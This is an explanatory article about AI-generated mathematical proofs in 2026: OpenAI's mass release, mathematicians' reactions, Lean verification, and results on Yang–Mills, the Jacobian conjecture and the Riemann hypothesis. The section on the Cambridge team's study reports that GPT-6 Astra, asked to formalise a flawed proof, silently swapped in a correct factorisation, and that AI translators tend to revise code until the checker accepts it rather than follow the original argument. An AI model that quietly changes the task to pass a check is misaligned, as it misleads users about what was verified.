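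David Hilbert asked the same question about whole-number solutions in 1900, as the tenth in a list of problems, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The obvious way to extend this result to fractions was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers among them. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find suitable equations. The model's 62-page proof concludes without using such equations that there is no procedure for fractions. But it relies on two other results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues list as unconfirmed. A mistake in either would leave a gap in this proof too.

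The release also contains a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they run AI models. The method students learn takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had reduced this to about n^2.37, and OpenAI's model reduced it to n^2.25. If n is 10,000, these formulas give a trillion, 3 billion and 1 billion. But they leave out a constant factor, which can be enormous for methods of this kind, and thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

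### Errors and rediscoveries

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. If each was in a separate manuscript, these 17 made up a little over 2 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. All three withdrawn proofs were for results without Lean proofs, and 719 manuscripts remained. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

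Thezvi argues that the proofs must be mostly sound, because many mathematicians would love to find mistakes and would otherwise have found more. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attracted expert readers at once, but weak for the rest, because four days is very little time to read hundreds of papers, many of them over 100 pages long. The writing also made the papers harder to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

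There seems to be no later count of errors, and no count of results that someone had already proved. At least one AI user said publicly that his own agents, using commercially available models, had solved some of the problems before 6 October. The release also contains harmless duplicates, since a family may include several proofs of the same theorem.

### Why OpenAI released everything at once

OpenAI wrote that it wanted the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and make further progress possible. It did not explain why it published them all on one day, but its September announcement is a likely reason. OpenAI had said then that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them. Anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it, and any delay in publishing prolonged that uncertainty.

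OpenAI's advisers also wanted a quick release. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the independent group formed in September, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford and Martin Hairer. It grew out of the Fields medallists' protest letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 28 medallists who signed the letter objected to companies using open problems to test their models, because this could close off lines of research before those lines produced new ideas. More than 8,000 other mathematicians added their names.

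OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited others to join, AGMAI explains. The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and press support, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

Because of that connection, some accounts wrongly credit the Institute with AGMAI's statement, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI published it on 29 September, a week before the release, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its request for views. The statement opens with the practice of testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. "We do not endorse this practice", the group wrote, and it asked the companies to stop. It then set out what a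 company should do if it had such results anyway, beginning with releasing them responsibly and as soon as possible.

OpenAI said that it had drawn on these recommendations. It followed some much more closely than others:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and called such testing important |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for alternatives |
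| Give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Did not name the model, published prompts and summaries for ten results, and gave an average for the computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for fewer than half the problems |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of attempts, but no list of failures |
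| Pay for work to help people understand the results, and let independent institutions allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI also asked companies to search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. OpenAI acknowledged that it had more to do on this and promised better citations and explanations in future releases. Its models could at least have attempted these tasks before 6 October. Doing so would have delayed the release, but AGMAI had asked for both speed and readability.

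On the night of the release, AGMAI called the release the beginning, not the end, of the process of human understanding. According to Mediafax, the group also said that its involvement did not validate the results. Engadget had mistakenly reported that the group confirmed them.

In Information Age, the mathematician suggests less generous motives. OpenAI may have wanted to divert attention from the Navier–Stokes dispute, or to strengthen the impression that it was close to human-level AI before a stock market launch that could value it at up to $1.4 trillion. These are guesses, and the table gives better grounds for criticism. A company can also have commercial motives for a release that its advisers wanted.

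### The Association for Human Mathematics

The angriest institutional response came on 7 October, when the Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's first request. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* quotes the statement's conclusion that releasing more than 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao shared the statement, which led TechRadar to present the call for a boycott as his own.

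The association was only a few weeks old, but more than 1,000 people had joined by later in October. They include professors and doctoral students, with members at MIT, Caltech and the Technical University of Munich, according to iXBT Live's *Более 1000 математиков обязались отказаться от использования ИИ в своих исследованиях*. The French article *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* describes two levels of commitment. "Vegetarians" refuse to work for or with AI companies, and do not use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books. "Vegans" also give up AI in every part of their research, though headlines often say that all members have done so.

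Sam Raskin of Yale University chose the vegetarian pledge because he was unsure about occasional use of AI for simple tasks. He also complained that leading figures in mathematics were quietly taking money from Anthropic or OpenAI, which he called "toxic". Members' reasons for joining include AI's environmental harm, job security and the wish to keep mathematics a rewarding human activity.

Their statement provoked some hostility. PJ Media's *Rage Against the Machine* (2026), a column on a conservative American website, objects that mathematicians study mathematics but do not own it. The columnist argues that taxpayers fund mathematics for the knowledge it produces and should not care whether a professor or ChatGPT produces it. This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody asked for the work, since no one has ever needed permission to prove a theorem. It does not answer the accurate complaint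 that OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice but disregarded the group's main request. The association's objection to publishing everything at once is harder to reconcile with AGMAI's advice. Once the proofs existed, holding most of them back would have left mathematicians working on problems that OpenAI had already solved.

### Why the scale mattered

The October release included results in nearly every mathematical specialism, all on the same evening, so it affected more mathematicians' own work than a single great theorem would, even Navier–Stokes. Isaac Kim, who works on quantum information, found a "shocking list" of problems from his own area. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain puzzles it is extremely hard even to tell the nearly solvable ones from the hopeless ones. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz,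 had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career.

The low cost also made it practical to attempt obscure problems. The Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars' worth of computing, so OpenAI had to decide that the problem was worth the money. If the estimate of $100 to $1,000 per problem also holds for failed attempts, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a company can work through entire lists, including problems that a doctoral student has only just started on.

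The effort needed to read proofs has fallen far less than the effort needed to produce them. Someone who read one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to finish the release. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, had warned even before the Navier–Stokes announcement that AI proofs were destroying the mathematical landscape. Keating's remark about feeling "almost besieged" fits the volume of proofs better than the loss of any one conjecture. On 26 October, before he and Green opened the London meeting, OpenAI announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics.

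## Can mathematicians check what AI companies announce?

When an AI company publishes a complete Lean proof, anyone with a computer can confirm that it proves the statement in the file. People still have to judge whether that statement is the one the company announced. They also have to compare the Lean proof with the written paper before treating it as a check on the paper. In autumn 2026, mathematicians found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean proof, and physicists found that the formal statement for Yang–Mills theory was too weak.

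### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A person or an AI usually writes the proof as short commands, such as simplifying an expression or applying a known theorem. Lean expands these commands into a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel examines only the finished chain, so its check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how.

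An author can get round the check, but the ways of doing so are easy to detect. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a gap in a proof and fill it later. An author can also add an axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, and could in principle assume the theorem itself. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* looked for both in a release of ten formal results. The main files had no gaps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

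The kernel could also contain a bug. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo, who thinks people trust computer-checked proofs too readily, keeps a running record of problems on Number 10, including flaws in kernels. One precaution is to check the proof again with an independent kernel, and the release that noze examined included files for this.

### When the statement means something else

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) from another in Lean always gives a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 rather than −1. Someone who wants to say that subtracting 1 always makes a number smaller might write `∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n`, which means "for every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n". This is false when n = 0, because 0 is not less than 0, so Lean will reject any attempt to prove it.

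That mistake at least gets noticed. A worse one is `∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n`, which means that some natural number stays the same when you subtract 1 from it. This is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a one-line proof, because 0 works. noze describes the result as "a theorem that is true and off target". Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for the integers, fixes both statements.

A research theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions, and any of them could contain a problem of this kind. Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, told a Stanford symposium in May that checking whether statements and definitions match a paper's intended meaning is "still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily.

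### The Cambridge team's comparison

On 6 October, the day of OpenAI's largest release, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study of the Navier–Stokes proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the Lean code proves the theorem, but asks whether the code also shows that the written paper is correct.

They begin with an example from school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The user asked the model to write "this argument" in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced code that compiled. The Lean proof was valid, but the user's own proof was still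 wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. An AI translating a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards the AI for following the original argument. If the original proof contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from the original argument.

The team then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code that OpenAI published alongside it. They did this by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming, and also used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They describe two discrepancies in detail.

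One is in a step where the paper solves an equation for an unknown function φ, given a known function F. The solution can be much rougher than F, so the proof needs a limit on how rough. Let |F|ᵣ stand for the largest size that F, or any of its derivatives up to the r-th, ever reaches. For every whole number m from 0 upwards, the paper and the code give these limits, where C and K are constants that depend on m:

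Paper: |φ|ₘ ≤ C × |F|ₘ₊₄

Lean code: |φ|ₘ ≤ K × |F|ₘ₊₅

To control φ's second derivative, for instance, the paper needs six derivatives of F and the code needs seven. The paper therefore claims more than the code proves. The theorem is unaffected, because the code proves it using the weaker limit. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger limit in other work would be relying on a claim that no computer has checked.

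The other discrepancy is in a lemma, or intermediate result, which shows that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper and the code both limit the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, but they use different formulas and arguments. The paper cites a known theorem that the code avoids. The code may avoid it because a Lean proof can't just cite a textbook and needs the theorem itself in Lean.

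The team acknowledges that the study does not show that anything in the paper is false. The study's examples cover a tiny part of a long document. The team thinks the Lean version of OpenAI's separate proof about the Euler equations very probably has similar mismatches, but it has only taken a preliminary look.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. They say this is even harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The argument covers all possible texts, including those with very awkward ambiguities, so it does not rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it found the mismatch in just over three minutes. OpenAI could have run similar comparisons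 before publishing.

Hansen himself thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked one proof while mathematicians have spent months reading the other. In September Scientific American wrote that Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof, which is a fair description of the Lean proof but not of the one in the paper.

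One remedy is to have an AI translate the Lean proof back into English. The Cambridge team objects that someone would then have to check that translation too. That is true, but the translation would at least start from an argument known to be valid, and readers who only wanted a correct proof could ignore the original paper.

### Kevin Buzzard's point

Three weeks after the Cambridge study, Kevin Buzzard said at the Royal Society that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Hindustan Times reports nothing else from his presentation, but places the remark directly after a warning that companies will cause confusion if they do not check that the Lean code matches the ideas behind a proof. Buzzard probably meant that this check is missing, although he may also have meant that the companies need to explain the results.

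Buzzard has promoted Lean among mathematicians for years, but at the Stanford symposium in May he pointed out that the libraries of formal mathematics have many gaps, because most mathematicians do not work on formalisation. When a definition is missing, an AI has to write its own before it can state the theorem, and The Stanford Daily reports that Buzzard considered it important to prevent wrong definitions. The risk of a wrong definition is small in elementary number theory, because thousands of people have used the same definitions, but much larger in quantum field theory, as the physicists examining the Yang–Mills proof discovered.

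The companies' part of the job is still valuable. A referee who has a complete Lean proof no longer needs to search hundreds of pages for a logical error, and can concentrate on the statement and the ideas. But the companies' work is not enough by the profession's standards. AGMAI, the independent advisory group, says that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone has to volunteer to do this for a paper that no human wrote.

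### The three results of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on the Monday before the meeting, and this time it asked outside experts how to release them. It wanted the experts "to act as shepherds, organizing groups to understand the new results", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. They gave different advice for each result, so OpenAI released each one differently.

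In computer science, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n unknowns, each either true or false. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, and better methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could reduce the base below some fixed number above 1, perhaps 1.2 or 1.01. The model found a method that beats every such number once n is large enough. The method also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions, and it needs only a modest amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

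Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems, in areas from databases to computational biology, have no fast solution. Those arguments no longer hold, though the problems may still have no fast solution. The new method may also be slow in practice. A method that took 2^√n steps for a problem with n unknowns would disprove the hypothesis too, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 unknowns.

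Infobae describes the result as close to solving a Millennium problem, presumably P versus NP, but smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* points out that the result does not settle that problem. P versus NP asks whether every puzzle whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means a number of steps like n² or n³, far fewer than 2^√n for large n.

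OpenAI published this proof and its Lean version at the same time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who first proposed the hypothesis, are examining and explaining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They are unpaid. They wrote in an open letter that their participation does not certify the result, and Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement, according to smartmania.cz.

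The model proved the local smoothing conjecture, but news reports describe this result in two ways. Infobae calls it a proof of a conjecture about waves that had been open since 1991, while Hindustan Times calls it a proof of the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, says that the proof also resolves the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions.

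Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture is about how waves focus. Ripples travelling inwards from a ring briefly pile up into a sharp peak at the centre. Sogge conjectured how much smoother a wave must be on average over time than it can be at its worst moment. The Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. The two are related because a wave can split into narrow beams, which overlap much as needles do. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture in 2025, part of the work for which Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026. OpenAI put the new proof on GitHub for anyone to study but did not set up a group to explain it.

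### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

The physics result was much harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI said that its models had proved that several quantum field theories exist in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The simplest is pure Yang–Mills theory, and proving that it exists is the first part of a Millennium problem. The others include quantum chromodynamics, which describes quarks and the force between them, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles.

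*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a Yang–Mills proof. OpenAI said that a model finished the written proof on 9 September. The company waited until the Lean version was complete, on 16 October, before giving the material to a committee of five physicists. The Nobel laureate David Gross chairs the committee, and the other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

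The committee decided to withhold the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in a statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they had not expected or asked for such an important claim, and thought it was their responsibility to check it before distributing it. They also review whether the proof gives fair credit to earlier work.

On 10 November, twelve days after the Royal Society meeting, the committee said it was satisfied that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. It published about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other people were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code. On 25 November the committee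 released everything else it had, marking each item as unassessed.

The committee's check found problems. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's original formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. A reader of Woit's blog had warned in October that an AI might correctly construct a quantum field theory that was useless because its particles never interacted. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

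It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Millennium problem, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He calls the proof a "very important milestone", but guesses that the mass gap, the other part of the problem, is still "pretty far off".

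### Is it really half of the Millennium problem?

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI has not solved even the first part. He objects to how the proof reaches infinite space. Physicists can define the theory on a grid of points inside a box, then try to make the grid finer and the box larger without limit. The results might never settle on a single answer. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … never settles, but taking every second term gives either 1, 1, 1, … or −1, −1, −1, …, and both of these do. A compactness argument shows that some selection of the terms must settle, but not that every selection that settles has the same limit.

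Under Witten and Jaffe's official description, compactness alone does not solve the existence part. A solution must also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of a quantum field theory. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it has not proved the mass gap or the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit.

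The wording supports Woit on the rule but does not specify how many properties are enough. The committee's tests established some, and Jaffe, who helped write the rule, was one of the five who accepted the result. That is evidence that the theorem is significant, though Jaffe has not explained publicly how it meets his own condition. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what the problem's authors meant by "existence".

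Woit makes a stronger case about the "unified completion of the Standard Model". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he points out that OpenAI's theory lacks the Higgs field, which gives many known particles their mass. A theory without it may be mathematically interesting, but it does not complete the Standard Model.

### Should the proof have been secret?

Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians thought such secrecy made needless errors more likely and risked creating an illusion of progress. According to Infobae, Jon Keating, one of the conveners, said the companies must show their results in full if mathematicians are to check and learn from them. The Leiden Declaration had warned in June about results announced in press releases without the information needed to evaluate them, as The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI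 use* reports.

AGMAI had advised against this approach a day before the announcement. The group argued that when a company picks who sees a result first, it creates unequal access, uses those people's reputations and can choose experts who suit it. After the announcement, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. According to Hairer, the group's members were free to criticise OpenAI because they had signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality.

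OpenAI presented the three ways of releasing results as an experiment and said it did not yet know which would be most useful. The committee makes a better case for a delay. It found a statement that was too weak and some missing credit, and it argues that readers are better off when a proof comes with an account of what it does and does not establish. Douglas and colleagues compare such a delay to the few days that the arXiv, the website where mathematicians and physicists post new papers, holds submissions while moderators look at them.

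The comparison with the arXiv fails because the arXiv does not advertise a paper's conclusions while holding the paper back. OpenAI announced its conclusions on 26 October, and journalists repeated them for a month before critics could read the written proof. The committee could also have tested the formal statement just as well with the files public, and other experts might then have found the weakness sooner.

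The committee has accepted part of this criticism. It still favors a short, fixed delay, but says physicists should decide on such a policy together, preferably through a professional society, and that it will withhold nothing until they do. Even a published proof can be hard to check. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who have posted their own work on Yang–Mills theory openly, say they too have an existence proof in four dimensions. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

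## What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

Mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. The best-known example is the four colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 cases and checked them with a computer. Nobody has found a conceptually clear proof since, as Terence Tao points out in *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, HeadTopics' Japanese summary of interviews with mathematicians.

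William Thurston, an American Fields medallist, discussed that proof in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand it, not because they doubted the result. Thurston denied that mathematicians are trying to meet "some abstract production quota". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his view that their success depends on whether they help people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

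Thurston also drew on his own early career. He had proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field, though he thought good questions remained. He had published proofs without passing on the ways of thinking behind them, and in his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent far more time explaining. Mathematicians now fear that AI will drive people out of fields in the same way.

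Human understanding was among the subjects of the London meeting and one of Keating's reasons for wanting companies to publish their results in full, according to Infobae. In their September letter, the Fields medallists had called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Hindustan Times. In comments to The Guardian in November, Geordie Williamson contrasted two results from Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one that mathematicians quickly understood and one that came with no explanation.

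### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about when one polynomial rule can undo another. For example, the rule that moves the point (x, y) to (x + y², y) slides each horizontal line sideways, and the rule that moves (x, y) to (x − y², y) slides it back.

A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks tiny areas near each point, or tiny volumes in three dimensions. It is negative if the rule also flips them, as a mirror does. Sliding leaves areas unchanged, so the determinant here is 1 everywhere. If a polynomial rule can be undone by another polynomial rule, its determinant is a non-zero constant. The conjecture was that the reverse also holds.

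Alpöge's counterexample, which took a weekend's work with Claude, moves (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant. Very close to the point (0, 0, 0), only the terms z, y and 2x matter, so the rule there is roughly (x, y, z) → (z, y, 2x). That doubles volumes and flips them, so the determinant is −2. Elsewhere many more terms come in, but they cancel and leave −2. Algebra software can confirm this in a moment.

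The second is to find two points that the rule sends to the same place. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives three: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All of them go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the sums are:

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

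No rule can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so the conjecture is false.

This calculation shows that the conjecture fails but not why. Alpöge announced the counterexample on 19 July, and the explanation took four more days. According to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), on 20 July Gallagher published a method for producing infinitely many others, on 21 July Tao wrote an account of it, and on 23 July Speyer explained the geometry.

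Speyer's explanation starts from the tangents of a curve. Two tangents to the parabola y = x² pass through the point (0, −1), one touching the curve at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, 1). A rule that takes a tangent and a position along it, and returns the point at that position, therefore sends two different inputs to (0, −1). This rule does not yet refute the conjecture, because its determinant varies and falls to zero where a tangent touches the curve, which is where two inputs merge into one.

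Alpöge's rule uses a more complicated curve. In complex coordinates, a typical point lies on three of the curve's tangents, so the rule can send three points to the same place. A third variable and some changes of coordinates cancel the part of the determinant that varies. The inputs that would have merged then go to infinity instead. The determinant only describes how the rule behaves near each point, so the conjecture's condition never ruled this out. Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical", since mathematicians have studied tangents to curves for centuries.

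By September there was a simpler way to find a counterexample. The third polynomial in Alpöge's rule factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If another polynomial rule could undo this one, it would turn that product back into a single variable. But a single variable is not a product of two non-constant polynomials, so no such rule exists. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) therefore starts with a polynomial that factorises, x + x²y, and looks for two others to go with it.

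Williamson said the counterexample showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But the two-dimensional case, which experts mostly care about, is still open, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The known counterexamples all need at least three dimensions.

### Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s. If you take any two of its rows, multiply them column by column and add up the results, you must get zero. The 2-by-2 case is:

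```
1   1
1  −1
```

Here the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A 3-by-3 table is impossible, because three numbers that are each 1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size has to be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 works, but nobody has proved it, so they have built the tables for one size or family of sizes at a time. From 2005 until this summer, the smallest size without a known table was 668.

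On 12 August Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced tables for 668 and the 11 other missing sizes below 2,000. Reynolds-Haertle had used Claude. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) describes the announcement as one long string of signs and a short program that assembles it into the tables. A computer can check the table of size 668 by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but this only confirms that the table is correct and doesn't explain how anyone found it.

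Alpöge had not explained his search for the Jacobian counterexample either. That mattered less, because experts could recognise a pattern in three short formulas. The pattern is much harder to see in the table of size 668, which has 446,224 entries.

Egan and colleagues found some of it. Each table contains four large blocks in an arrangement that specialists already knew, sometimes with a border. Four sequences of 166 signs determine the blocks for size 668. That still leaves 2^664 combinations, or about 10^200, which is too many to try. Five of the larger tables show a trace of the search method. A sequence of signs breaks down into regular waves of different frequencies, as a sound does, and in these tables the waves are almost equally strong. The team estimates that at most one in 10^17 otherwise similar solutions would have waves this even, so the search was probably restricted to sequences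 of this kind. The team found no such trace at size 668.

Williamson's complaint that the result gave no hint of how anyone reached it was fair in August but is a little too strong now. Egan and colleagues also built tables for 16 more sizes, which leaves 95 unknown sizes up to 10,000. But the conjecture is no closer to a proof, because even a long list of examples doesn't supply a reason that works for every multiple of 4.

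### Buried ideas and proof digestion

Even when a proof contains reasons, readers may not see them. Bryna Kra told The Guardian that the AI proofs she had looked at were inelegant and that their ideas were hard to find. VietNamNet explains that people often spend months polishing a proof until its central idea is clear, whereas companies train their models to find answers. Kra wants mathematicians to rework the proofs until they can see why a result is true.

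Tao calls this work "proof digestion", a term he introduced at the Stanford symposium in May. It means simplifying a proof, explaining it to others, and connecting it to earlier mathematics and future questions. According to The Stanford Daily, he said the right measure of progress was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", rather than generating or verifying a proof. He then repeated Thurston's measure of success almost word for word.

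The hard part of Tao's test is answering questions. A speaker could read out a proof without understanding it, but could not explain why a step needs a certain assumption, or say whether the method works on a similar problem. The Jacobian counterexample passed within days because Speyer could explain why it worked and Gallagher could produce more counterexamples. An expert could now give a good talk on the structure of the Hadamard tables, but could not answer the obvious question of how Claude found the one for 668.

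Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed with Tao on this at the same symposium. He said that people might outsource thinking to AI within a few years, but that "you have to do the understanding for yourself."

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, three weeks after the London meeting, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. He posted a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, and within a day two groups of Lean experts had confirmed the proof was correct. Kevin Buzzard, who took part in the check, said that "we just don't know what the proof is", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

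Alpöge did not fully know either. He had chosen the general approach, but Claude went well beyond him, and he warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He did not publish the version in ordinary language, which he said was a quarter of a million pages of "slop", though he later called the number a joke. Nobody, including Alpöge, could have given Tao's talk on the day of the announcement.

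Brian Conrad of Stanford University called releasing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous." Frank Calegari defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge had found the right book and taken it off the shelf, without pretending to have written it in the usual way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

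Calegari is right that Alpöge was open about what he did not understand. Publishing at once also spared others from working on a solved problem. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature an intelligible account should have come first. His objection became stronger when Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic produced a far shorter version in only five days. Waiting a week would have done little harm and saved readers a great deal of trouble.

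### What the bare result is worth

A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and the AI company Axiom, said in an interview before the announcement that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics. Those papers' conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Keating calls "vastly more important". One result that relied on it is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. If the hypothesis is true, the test can settle whether a 300-digit number is prime with fewer than a million short calculations. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a slower test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Miller's test works as long as the hypothesis is true,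 whether or not the people using it know why it is.

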